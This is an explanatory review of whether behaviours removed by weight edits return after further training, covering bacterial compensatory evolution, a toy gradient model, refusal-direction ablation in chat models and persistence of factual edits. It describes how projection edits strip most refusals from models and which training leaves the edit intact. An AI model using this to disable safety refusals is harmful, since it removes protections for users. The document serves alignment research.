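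In *Evolutionary rescue of spherical mreB deletion mutants of the rod-shape bacterium*, Yulo, Desprat and colleagues (2025) deleted *mreB*, a gene that *Pseudomonas fluorescens* needs to grow as a rod. The mutants were spheres that varied widely in size. Many of the largest and smallest failed to produce offspring, and fitness fell to 77 percent of normal. After 1,000 generations, all ten populations were about as fit as the original rod-shaped bacteria, but they were still spherical.

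In seven of the ten populations, the researchers found mutations in *pbp1A*, the gene for an enzyme that builds the cell wall. When they put two of these mutations into the original mutant, its cells returned to nearly normal size but not to a rod shape. Evolution had repaired the defect that reduced fitness, the variation in size. Whether the bacteria seem to have recovered fully or not at all therefore depends on whether a researcher measures only growth or only shape.

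### How much comes back

Recovery is often partial. Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, evolved 20 populations from each of 37 yeast deletion strains for 500 generations. Their control strain, which lacks a gene that makes no difference to growth, gained 3.4 percent in fitness. Subtracting this from another strain's gain and dividing by its initial deficit gives the share of the gap that evolution closed:

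share closed = (strain's gain − control's gain) / initial deficit

| Deleted gene | Initial deficit (%) | Average gain (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IRA2* | 4.4 | 7.8 | 100% |
| *TPS1* | 24.4 | 21.8 | 75% |
| *HXK2* | 24.5 | 13.4 | 41% |
| *ELP4* | 14.0 | 2.7 | none |

Deleting *ELP4* or any one of four related genes in the study reduced fitness by 12 to 14 percent, and none of the five strains gained noticeably more fitness than the control. A large deficit therefore doesn't guarantee recovery, even though less fit strains gained more on average.

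The yeast's gains came partly from compensating for the missing gene and partly from adapting to the laboratory. Rojas Echenique and colleagues put the deleted gene back into 98 of the evolved populations to see what the new mutations did without the deletion. In most cases the mutations still helped, though often less than they had helped yeast missing the gene.

A virus that infects bacteria also recovered only partly from losing a gene. In *Compensatory evolution for a gene deletion is not limited to its immediate functional network*, Harcombe, Springman and Bull (2009) deleted the gene for DNA ligase, an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA, from the virus T3. They grew the virus in bacteria whose own ligase worked poorly. Two populations each accumulated about a dozen compensating mutations, but their fitness stayed well below that of an adapted virus with the gene intact. In hosts with normal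 ligase, the virus's fitness came close to the presumed limit, so the extent of recovery depended on what the host could supply.

### New weaknesses after the repair

Selection repairs a strain only for the conditions in which it grows. Szamecz and colleagues tested 237 evolved populations in 14 environments and compared each with its unevolved ancestor. Fitness had improved in 52 percent of the combinations and declined in 8 percent. Populations with the same deletion differed more from one another in these environments than in the medium where they had evolved, which was not true of the controls.

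Whether a mutation compensates for a lost gene can depend on the growth medium and the yeast's other genes. Yeast without *RPB9* grew better after also losing *WHI2*, but the benefit disappeared in medium containing cycloheximide, a drug that blocks protein production. A mutation in *MGA2* helped yeast that lacked *MDM34*, but only in non-acidic media, and it harmed yeast that still had *MDM34*. As a favourable side effect, populations without *RPL6B* or *ATP11* ended up growing 24 to 26 percent better than normal yeast in salty medium.

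Mutations that compensate for a lost gene can also remove the benefit of restoring it, which biologists call entrenchment. Yeast without *ADE2* cannot complete the pathway that makes adenine, a building block of DNA, and a toxic intermediate builds up. In all five populations that Rojas Echenique and colleagues sequenced, the yeast had lost an enzyme from an earlier step, so the intermediate never formed. The cells still could not make adenine, and putting *ADE2* back no longer helped them.

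Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, searched for such changes across the whole genome. Before a yeast cell can form a bud, it must establish polarity, meaning that certain proteins gather on one side. Deleting *BEM1* nearly abolishes this ability, but earlier work had shown that losing two more genes, *BEM3* and *NRP1*, restores almost normal growth. Kingma and colleagues let transposons disrupt genes at random in millions of cells lacking all three genes and in millions of normal cells, then grew each collection and identified which disruptions remained common.

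The two strains differed in how well they tolerated disruption of about 880 genes, more than 13 percent of the total. The compensated strain was less tolerant for 468 of these genes and more tolerant for 414, and the decreases in tolerance were larger on average. It had become more dependent on many genes for polarity and protein production, and less dependent on many genes for signalling and for microtubules, the fibres that help to move a cell's contents. An ordinary growth test would have shown little of this, because the two strains grow at nearly the same rate.

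The method required the cells to grow on galactose for a time, so some of the differences may be specific to that medium. Kingma and colleagues showed that the compensated strain has different vulnerabilities, but because they did not screen a strain that lacked only *BEM1*, they could not separate those caused by the original loss from those caused by the repair.

### Whether known interactions predict the path

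Klim, Zielenkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories*, tested whether losing one gene leads to changes in the genes it interacts with. They used yeast that lacked *COG7* or *NUP133*, two genes with unusually many known interactions. They grew three populations of each strain for about 200 generations in continuous culture, where fresh medium flows in steadily. They also evolved versions of these strains that also lacked *MSH2*, whose loss raises the mutation rate, for about 350 generations.

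Across all the populations, including controls, eight mutations probably disabled a gene. The published interaction map predicted that one of these would be beneficial, five would have no effect and two would be harmful. The one predicted to be beneficial involved the missing *MSH2* rather than *COG7* or *NUP133*. Most of the other changes, in both DNA and gene activity, looked like adaptation to the culture conditions.

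This seems to conflict with the finding by Szamecz and colleagues that repairs cluster near the lost function, but the two studies addressed somewhat different questions. Klim and colleagues also found mutations in genes with related functions, two for *COG7* and five for *NUP133*. These mutations could be compensatory, but the team did not test them. The genes were not among the partners one would have picked from the map. However, eight mutations are very few, and the map came from yeast grown under other conditions. Selection for a repair may also have been weak, since some of the strains initially grew only slightly more slowly than normal.

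Harcombe and colleagues found compensating mutations even further from the lost function, including several in genes for the virus's tail, which has no known role in copying DNA. Without its tail mutations, one evolved virus could no longer form plaques (clear spots where a virus has killed the bacteria) on the host with poor ligase. Knowing what a gene does can therefore suggest where some compensating mutations will occur, but not all of them.

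### Random mutations and directed gradients

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection can act only on those that have already occurred. In training, the gradient gives the direction in which changing each weight should lower the loss. The choice of training examples adds some randomness, but improvement does not depend on a helpful change arising by chance. The yeast clones gained about six single-letter mutations in 400 generations, whereas one training step can slightly adjust nearly every weight.

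Reversion is often rarer than compensation in evolution because it requires a mutation at one particular site, while mutations at many other sites can compensate. This explanation does not carry over to networks, because at every step a gradient can both reverse an edit and compensate for it elsewhere. Yet the edits that Glass and colleagues made stayed almost entirely in place, even where the behaviour returned. Explaining this requires an argument about gradients rather than about the supply of mutations. In simulations by Pennings and colleagues, a larger supply of mutations favoured reversion when compensation was only partial, which might suggest that training would mostly undo an edit.

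A population also contains many genomes, so different repairs can spread and compete, as *pbp1A* mutations apparently did in some of the spherical bacteria. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a single set of weights, so any repairs it makes have to work together in the same network.

Yeast and networks can also face different pressure to recover. Szamecz and colleagues chose deletions that slowed growth, so a successful repair brought an immediate advantage. In a network, restoring the behaviour that an edit removed may not improve performance on the fine-tuning data. The yeast experiments are therefore most relevant to edits that make the network worse at the task it is trained on next.

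## Why further training can restore a behaviour around an edit

Because gradient descent keeps no record of the network before an edit, it has no tendency of its own to restore what the edit removed. To see when a deleted behaviour returns anyway, let B measure how strongly the network shows it. After one small step of plain gradient descent,

change in B ≈ −η ∇B · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ∇B gives, for each weight, how B would change if that weight moved slightly. The behaviour grows only if the changes that lower the loss also strengthen it. This happens when the data rewards the behaviour directly, for example because it contains refusals. It can also happen when the data rewards something else that depends on some of the same weights, although in that case the behaviour may just as well weaken.

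The original model can still affect training through the loss or the data. A developer might penalise departures from its outputs, or fine-tune on text it generated. Optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of recent gradients, but a new fine-tuning run normally starts these from zero.

### A behaviour spread over many paths

A toy model shows how a behaviour can return in full while the edit stays almost entirely in place. It is an illustration, not a description of a real transformer. Suppose that the strength s of a behaviour is the sum of n path weights:

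s = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each weight starts at 1/n, so s = 1. If p is the share of the training data that exercises the behaviour, let the loss be

L = (p/2)(1 − s)²

An edit now sets w₁ to zero, which lowers s to 1 − 1/n. The loss has the same derivative for every path, −p(1 − s), so each training step adds the same amount to every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηp(1 − s)

Because all n weights grow, each step shrinks the deficit 1 − s by a fraction ηpn. If the steps are small, then after t steps

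1 − s ≈ (1/n) exp(−ηpnt)

Training adds 1/n² to each of the n weights, which together restores the missing 1/n. The edited weight, w₁, therefore ends at 1/n² instead of its original 1/n. With n = 100, the edit lowers w₁ from 0.01 to 0, and training then raises it to 0.0001. Training has restored the behaviour completely but has undone only 1 percent of the edit.

Further training pushes the edited weight back toward its original value as strongly as it pushes any other weight. The edit stays mostly in place because 99 other weights also change to help restore the behaviour.

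Sharing the repair equally is also the smallest change that works. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that for linear models with this kind of loss, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point, which here is the edited network. Restoring w₁ alone would move the weights by 0.01, while spreading the repair over 100 paths moves them by 0.001.

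Other versions of the toy model give different results:

| Version | Final strength of the behaviour | Share of the edit undone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 paths | 1 | 1% |
| 100 paths, w₁ held at zero | 1 | 0% |
| 100 paths, p = 0 | 0.99 | 0% |
| One path | 1 | 100% |
| One path, held at zero | 0 | 0% |

Holding w₁ at zero throughout training slows recovery by only about 1 percent, because the other 99 paths still grow. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, likewise argues that removing one gradient direction for a concept will eventually fail in real networks if the data implies that concept, because the model will learn another way to express it.

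If p = 0, the loss doesn't depend on the behaviour, so the deficit remains however long training continues. If the network has only one path for the behaviour, training can restore the behaviour only by reversing the edit, so keeping that path constrained during training prevents recovery.

### When the edit removes nearly everything

Deleting one of 100 equal paths removes only 1 percent of the behaviour, but the edits by Glass and colleagues removed most refusals. Deleting 94 of the paths wouldn't reproduce their result either, because training would then undo 94 percent of the edit.

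The toy model fits better if the behaviour starts on one path, with w₁ = 1 and the other 99 weights at zero but free to grow. Deleting w₁ then removes the whole behaviour. Further training spreads the repair equally across all 100 paths, so each ends at 0.01 and only 1 percent of the edit is undone. The behaviour therefore doesn't have to be spread out before the edit, as long as many other weights could support it. These unused paths contribute nothing until training changes them, so they are not the kind of backups that ablation reveals.

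Some paths may affect the behaviour more strongly than others. Suppose that changing a weight on the edited path affects the behaviour ten times as much as the same change on any other path. The edited path's gradient is then ten times as large, so training changes its weight ten times as much, and each unit of that change has ten times the effect. The edited path therefore contributes 100 times as much to the repair as any other path. With 99 other paths, training would undo about half of the edit. Low edit reversal thus suggests that the edited weights provide only a small part of the network's total capacity to produce the behaviour.

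Recovery is faster when more of the training data exercises the behaviour. With n = 100 and η = 0.01, the deficit halves in about 7 steps if a tenth of the data does so, and in about 700 steps if a thousandth does. Glass and colleagues estimate that explicit refusals made up about 0.1 percent of their supervised fine-tuning data, or roughly one example in every four batches. These examples should change an unedited model little, because it already refuses harmful requests. The edited model gives them a low probability, so they produce larger gradients that push it back towards refusing.

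### Projection edits and paths with two factors

In a transformer, a signal must usually pass through several matrices to affect the output. The simplest case is a path with two factors, w = uv. With the same loss, the derivatives are

∂L/∂u = −p(1 − s)v
∂L/∂v = −p(1 − s)u

If an edit sets u to zero but leaves v alone, u still has a gradient and can grow back. If the edit sets both to zero, neither has a gradient, so the path stays at zero even if every training example rewards the behaviour.

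For a projection edit, u stands for how strongly earlier matrices write along the direction d, and v for how strongly later layers respond to it. The edit removes the writing but not the response. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, and z the internal activation that the edited matrix W receives. One training step then changes what W writes along d by

−η (dᵀg) zᵀ

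If later layers read d in a way that affects the loss, dᵀg is generally not zero, and training can change the weights so that they write along d again. But the new pattern depends on the activations z in the current training data, so it may differ from the pattern that the edit removed.

Glass and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Fine-tuning changed what the matrices wrote along d about 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along a random direction, with each change measured relative to the original amount along that direction. In the six runs with a full projection edit, the cosine similarity between the change along d and the original pattern was only 0.071, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no alignment.

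But this doesn't show that writing along d restored refusal. After refusal ablation, the ratio of the change along d to the change along a random direction was 4.1 under reinforcement learning and 2.5 under supervised fine-tuning, yet refusal returned mainly under supervised fine-tuning. The absolute change along d was larger under supervised fine-tuning, but still only about 2 percent of the original strength. Glass and colleagues did not trace which components restored the behaviour.

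A developer could also edit the later matrices so that they no longer read d. In the toy model, this sets both factors to zero and closes the path. The behaviour could still return through other directions, and the path stays closed only if both factors are exactly zero. If both are small, each gives the other a small gradient and the path can slowly regrow.

Multiplying weights together also complicates the rule that training finds the nearest solution. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) studies gradient descent on a matrix written as a product of factors. It gives evidence that training with small steps from near zero tends to find solutions with a low nuclear norm, which usually combine only a few independent patterns. A real transformer may therefore concentrate a repair in a few components instead of spreading it evenly.

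### Recovery as a side effect

Further training can restore a behaviour that is absent from the new data if the behaviour shares weights with the task being trained. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in small transformers with known abilities in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). For example, they took a model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could keep counting the first letter and add a constant.

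Jain and colleagues use "wrapper" for an addition, learned in training, that changes a network's output but leaves the original ability intact. Removing a few weights or neurons often exposed the old ability, and further training on a task that needed it could revive it within a few steps. They warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could remove a safety wrapper in the same way. Their wrappers came from training rather than a targeted edit, but a projection edit also leaves much of the original mechanism in place.

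Training on text written by the original model could also restore the behaviour. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates a theorem about a student model that trains on the outputs of a teacher, where the teacher started from the student's weights and then moved away. If the outputs carry enough information about that move, the student's first training step goes partly in the same direction. When the edited model is the student and the original model is the teacher, the difference between them is the edit, so the first step should partly reverse a small edit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will continue in that direction.

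In practice, this route seems to depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. In three models, the preference did not pass under full fine-tuning. Low-rank training, which restricts weight changes to a small number of patterns, did transfer it, but only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transferring the preference. The toy model, which uses plain gradient descent, leaves out such differences.

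### The claim that language models are elastic

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue more generally that fine-tuned language models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text. They call this elasticity. It includes resistance (pretrained models are hard to move away from their original behaviour) and rebound (models return faster the further alignment training has moved them).

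In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing them together with limited capacity. Suppose the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the alignment dataset, and someone adds a small third dataset. Ji and colleagues derive that, as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

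The main problem with applying the theorem to ordinary fine-tuning is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together. During fine-tuning, the loss no longer includes the pretraining data, so the size of that dataset can't directly affect the weight updates. Pretraining may have left the weights in a state from which some changes are easier than others, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

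The proof also assumes that all the datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as their main theoretical limitation. The paper also seems to contain a sign error. They define the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length per unit of text, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but they interpret an increase as worse compression.

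To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones (forwards), and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on one instruction dataset, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but some of the other differences were below 0.001. The two directions also used different texts, so the losses may have been lower backwards because the earlier versions' outputs were easier to predict.

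Rebound was tested by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended worse. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Reversing the order, with negative reviews first, gave similar results.

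These experiments can't distinguish a pull towards pretraining from the effect of learning the new data, because the second dataset always opposed the first. In the toy model, training towards s = 0 also makes a higher starting value fall faster, since each step is proportional to the remaining distance. But the higher value never drops below one that started lower, so the toy model doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up worse.

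### Following the data or returning to pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a possible explanation that doesn't require a memory of pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the model's output scores is the difference between the model's probabilities and those in the data. They call the effect of the data the driving force and the effect of the model's current probabilities the rebound force. The toy model's p(1 − s) has the same two parts, a push of p from the data minus ps from the current state.

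Let a be the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, if aligned and unaligned answers are equally concentrated on a few tokens, the rebound force is proportional to

c(1 − 2a)

where c measures that concentration. The force lowers a when it is above one half and raises it when it is below. It therefore pushes towards an even split, wherever pretraining left the model. It is also stronger when the model's answers are less varied, which might explain Ji and colleagues' result if extra positive training made the answers narrower.

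Huang and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in a second stage of training, even when compared at the same level of safety. This also happened when the second stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that does not target safety. The Alpaca result is not clear evidence of a general pull, because all the models had been trained on Alpaca just before their safety training, and returning to it could itself favour their earlier behaviour.

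They also trained models on one kind of data, reversed the effect, and then trained them on the first kind again. Models with longer initial training relearned faster, although all started the final stage with similar scores. The two-factor path shows how this can happen. If u = 0, the behaviour is absent whatever the value of v, but it initially returns 100 times as fast with v = 1 as with v = 0.1. The update rule doesn't store earlier training, but the weights can retain traces of it. Huang and colleagues note that a pull towards pretraining alone doesn't explain these differences.

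In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide partial support for elasticity using harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset. Training on examples that produced large gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions than training on examples that produced moderate gradients. Attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 18.4 percent of the time after training on the large-gradient examples, compared with 5.8 percent after training on the moderate-gradient ones.

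In some final-layer weights, larger gradients pointed slightly more in the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. The middle layers showed no such effect. Many of the high-gradient examples had short answers, whereas the aligned models tend to give long ones. The models may therefore have been learning a new format and losing safety as a side effect.

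*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports no evidence of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predict, in which further training returns a model towards its pretraining behaviour. After post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the models were trained further on a substantial number of tokens of harmless data. Their misalignment generally stayed where it was at the end of post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed results for values instilled between pretraining and post-training. In some studies the values survived later reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

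Elasticity also predicts the opposite of Glass and colleagues' main result. Bach and colleagues point out that pretraining text usually lacks safety constraints, so a pull towards pretraining should make a model refuse less. Yet after the edits removed most refusals, supervised fine-tuning brought many of them back. The refusals in the fine-tuning data explain this without any general pull towards pretraining.

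## Training after a one-off edit to the weights

If gradient training restores a deleted behaviour only when the new data favour it, the same edit should survive some kinds of further training and not others. Glass and colleagues observed both outcomes in five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (three from the Llama family, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B). They edited the models, trained them further on ordinary data, and measured both the behaviour and the edited weights.

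### Two edits and two kinds of training

To find the refusal direction, they ran harmful and harmless prompts through each model, averaged the activations over each set and took the difference. They then used the projection edit to weaken or remove this direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream. For brevity, they compared prompts with and without an instruction to answer very briefly, and strengthened what the matrices write along the resulting direction:

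W′ = W + a d dᵀW

With a = 0.5, for example, a matrix writes 1.5 times as much along d as before. The edit can only amplify what the model already writes along d.

Each edited model went through two kinds of training separately. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to reproduce answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it wrote its own answers to prompts from a dialogue dataset, and training favoured answers that scored well with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer.

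The researchers measured refusal on 100 harmful requests, with another language model judging whether each response was a refusal. They measured brevity as the average answer length on 300 questions that asked for a very brief answer. The averages over the five models were:

| | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
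| Tokens per answer | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Glass and colleagues report these results as preservation, which is 1 minus behavioural recovery. A value above 1 means that training pushed the behaviour further in the direction of the edit. After SFT, preservation averaged 0.31 for the refusal edit and 0.73 for the brevity edit. After RLHF, it was 0.98 and 1.03.

The brevity average after SFT combines two different outcomes. The three Llama models kept their answers as short as the edit had made them, or shortened them further. SOLAR's answers returned to 128.2 tokens, slightly above their original 126.5, and Qwen3-14B's regained most of the little length they had lost.

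### Recovery against unedited models

The last column below measures the recovery of refusal against unedited copies given the same SFT.

| Model | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Unedited, then SFT | Recovery against original | Recovery against unedited copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 62% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 53% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 44% | 46% |
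| Qwen3-14B | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 85% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 104% | 70% |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 69% | 62% |

The control lowered the average from 69 to 62 percent. Most of the edit's effect still disappeared, but it didn't disappear completely in any model.

Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after SFT, so it is unclear whether SOLAR's longer answers mean that the edit stopped working. If the same training had lengthened an unedited SOLAR's answers to, say, 180 tokens, the edit would still be shortening them by about 50 tokens. They also report no control for refusal after RLHF, but this matters less because the edited models' refusal rates hardly changed and RLHF is unlikely to have made the unedited models stop refusing.

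### Why RLHF may have left the edits alone

Glass and colleagues warn against concluding from these runs that SFT brings refusals back and RLHF doesn't, because the runs differed in other respects. RLHF used different prompts, ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024, and had a tenth of the learning rate (the step size η). In the models with the refusal edit, RLHF changed what the matrices write along d by 0.7 percent of the original amount, compared with 2.1 percent for SFT. RLHF may have preserved the edit only because it changed the weights less.

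The two methods also differed in how they could train the models to refuse. The SFT data contained about 260 written refusals to imitate. RLHF used only the prompts, so the reward model could reward a refusal only when the edited model happened to produce one.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability q, which depends on an internal score x through the logistic function, and that a refusal earns Δr more reward than a harmful answer. The average push on x is then

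from a written refusal in SFT: 1 − q
from reward in RLHF: q(1 − q)Δr

At q = 0.06, the push is 0.94 in SFT and 0.056Δr in RLHF, so the RLHF push is about 17 times weaker if Δr is 1. This calculation leaves out the reward rescaling in real RLHF. But an edit that removes almost all refusals also removes most of the examples that RLHF could reinforce.

Reinforcement learning may also change fewer weights in general. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6 to 15 percent. They attribute this mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. But they count any change of up to 0.00001 as no change, so many of the "unchanged" weights may have moved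 slightly.

The 260 refusals are the obvious candidate for what caused the recovery under SFT, but Glass and colleagues did not vary their number, so the evidence does not show that they did. Repeating the SFT runs without the refusals would test this.

### Whether an intact edit implies rerouting

Besides edit reversal, Glass and colleagues report a vector recovery ratio, based on the total strength of writing along d:

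ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

ρ is 0 if the strength is the same as right after the edit and 1 if it is back at its original level. Across the 20 runs (five models, two edits and two kinds of training), ρ averaged 0.004 and edit reversal averaged 0.09 percent. The highest edit reversal, 0.79 percent, came from SOLAR after the refusal edit and SFT, the run with the greatest behavioural recovery.

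They conclude that the behaviour must have returned through other pathways. It is well established that training did not restore the old weights, but the conclusion about other pathways is less certain.

One problem is that fine-tuning changed the weights too little to undo much of any large edit. After a full projection edit, the matrix writes nothing along d, so ρ is just the size of the new writing relative to the old. If θ is the angle between the two patterns,

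edit reversal = ρ cos θ

Edit reversal is 0.14 percent when ρ is 0.02, just above the highest value in any run, and cos θ is at its average of 0.071. At the same ρ, edit reversal would have been only 2 percent even if the new writing had matched the old pattern perfectly. In the refusal runs with SFT, training changed the writing along a random direction by about 1 percent. To undo the edit, it would have had to change the writing along d about a hundred times as much.

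Low edit reversal was therefore almost certain here, whether or not training tends to undo edits. How such small changes restored most of the refusals still needs explaining. The n-path model is one possible explanation, since many small changes can add up, but it doesn't identify which components changed.

The correlation between the two kinds of recovery is also inconclusive. Glass and colleagues found no significant relationship between ρ and behavioural recovery (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). But with only 20 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for r is about −0.24 to 0.61, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The runs also mix two edits and two kinds of training.

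Refusal could even have returned partly through d itself, despite a small ρ. The length of dᵀW measures everything the matrix writes along d, including writing that has nothing to do with harmful requests. As an invented example, suppose the original pattern had length 1, but only 0.05 of it responded to the features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If training adds a new pattern of length 0.02, and 0.01 of that responds to those features, it restores 20 percent of the useful signal, yet ρ is only 2 percent and edit reversal can be as low as 0.05 percent.

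A direct test would be to remove d from the activations of the fine-tuned model while it runs. The refusals would disappear again if they depend on d, and remain if the model now produces them another way. Glass and colleagues expect them to remain but have not run this test. They also measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, not changes to the token embedding or to the matrices that read from the residual stream.

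### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Researchers also edit models to change individual facts, for example so that a model names Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile. Such an edit replaces one answer with another instead of suppressing a behaviour, and later training on unrelated text does not directly penalise the new answer.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether these edits survive fine-tuning. Two of their editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculate changes to the MLP weights in a few layers. AlphaEdit also restricts the changes to directions meant to leave the model's other knowledge intact. After editing, the team fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, a low-rank method. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer, as a percentage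 of 1,000 edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J (6B) | AlphaEdit | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | MEMIT | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | AlphaEdit | 93 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 51 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 93 | 50 | 24 |

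How many edits survived depended heavily on the combination of model, editing method and training. Full fine-tuning left almost all the edits in GPT-J intact but removed most of those in Llama 2. A third method, MEND, uses a separate network to turn a gradient into a weight change. Its edits had lower success rates before fine-tuning, which reduced them further, for example from 82 to 63 percent in Llama 3.1 with DoRA, a LoRA variant.

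AlphaEdit's edits were often the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because they have little effect on the model's other outputs and therefore on the loss. Some edits that failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, possibly because it removed other edits that were interfering with them.

### Freezing the edited layers

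Fine-tuning can undo edits even when the edited layers are frozen, so changes to the edited weights aren't the only cause. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits from the CounterFact dataset. An edit counts as successful on CounterFact if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. Before fine-tuning, 96 percent of the edits succeeded. That fell to 66 percent when they trained only the edited layers, and to 72 percent when they trained only the other layers.

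They also report that 98 percent of edits succeeded after training all layers, and conclude that training some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them. That comparison is doubtful, because the all-layer figures (98 percent for 100 edits and 90.55 percent for 1,000) are identical to those in their main results for GPT2-XL after DoRA. The main results for Llama 2 after DoRA are 61 and 56.9 percent. If those are the right figures, training all layers removed slightly more edits than either partial method, as one would expect.

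The result for training only the unedited layers doesn't depend on this comparison. The edited weights were frozen, so edit reversal was exactly zero, but about a quarter of the successful edits still stopped working, meaning that the original answer was again at least as probable as the new one.

Freezing layers worked better for Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They used ROME, which changes a fact by editing a single MLP matrix, to make one edit at a time in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. They then fine-tuned a group of five adjacent layers. The edits survived worst when layer 10 was at the centre of the group, and better when the group didn't include it. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as facts the model had learned in pretraining.

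The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in editing method, model and fine-tuning data, and AlphaEdit spreads each edit over several layers. Changes outside the edited layers can disable an edit, but how often this happens seems to depend on how the edit works and which other layers change.

Wen and Zhang also compared edited facts with pretrained ones under full fine-tuning. They removed texts that shared keywords with either kind of fact, so that the new data would neither contradict nor reinforce the facts. The edited facts were more fragile, even though the model gave them a probability above 99 percent right after editing, far higher than it gave the pretrained facts.

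### Losing an edit without regaining the fact

When an edit stopped working in Wen and Zhang's 50 tests, the model usually moved to a related term and seldom returned to its original answer. For example, given the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", GPT-2 XL originally gave Microsoft a probability of 0.26. After the edit, it gave Apple 0.99. After two epochs (passes through the fine-tuning data), its leading answers were Intel at 0.25 and Nokia at 0.15, and Microsoft was not among the top three.

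Cheng and colleagues saw the same with an edit that changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. In another case, the model returned to its original answer. Only the second case meets the definition of behavioural recovery, but a measure that records just whether the edited answer survived cannot distinguish the two.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that much of the old knowledge is still there after a ROME edit, whereas Wen and Zhang infer that ROME is good at erasing it. Holmov's team trained a mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits made with ROME or MEMIT. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one again, while removing few weights and changing the model's other outputs as little as possible.

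The team trained a separate mask for each combination of method and model. A mask that removed 4.5 to 15.3 percent of the weights in one edited layer made the original answer win for 68 to 82 percent of facts it had not been trained on. Since the mask was not trained on those facts, the answers must have come from what remained of the model.

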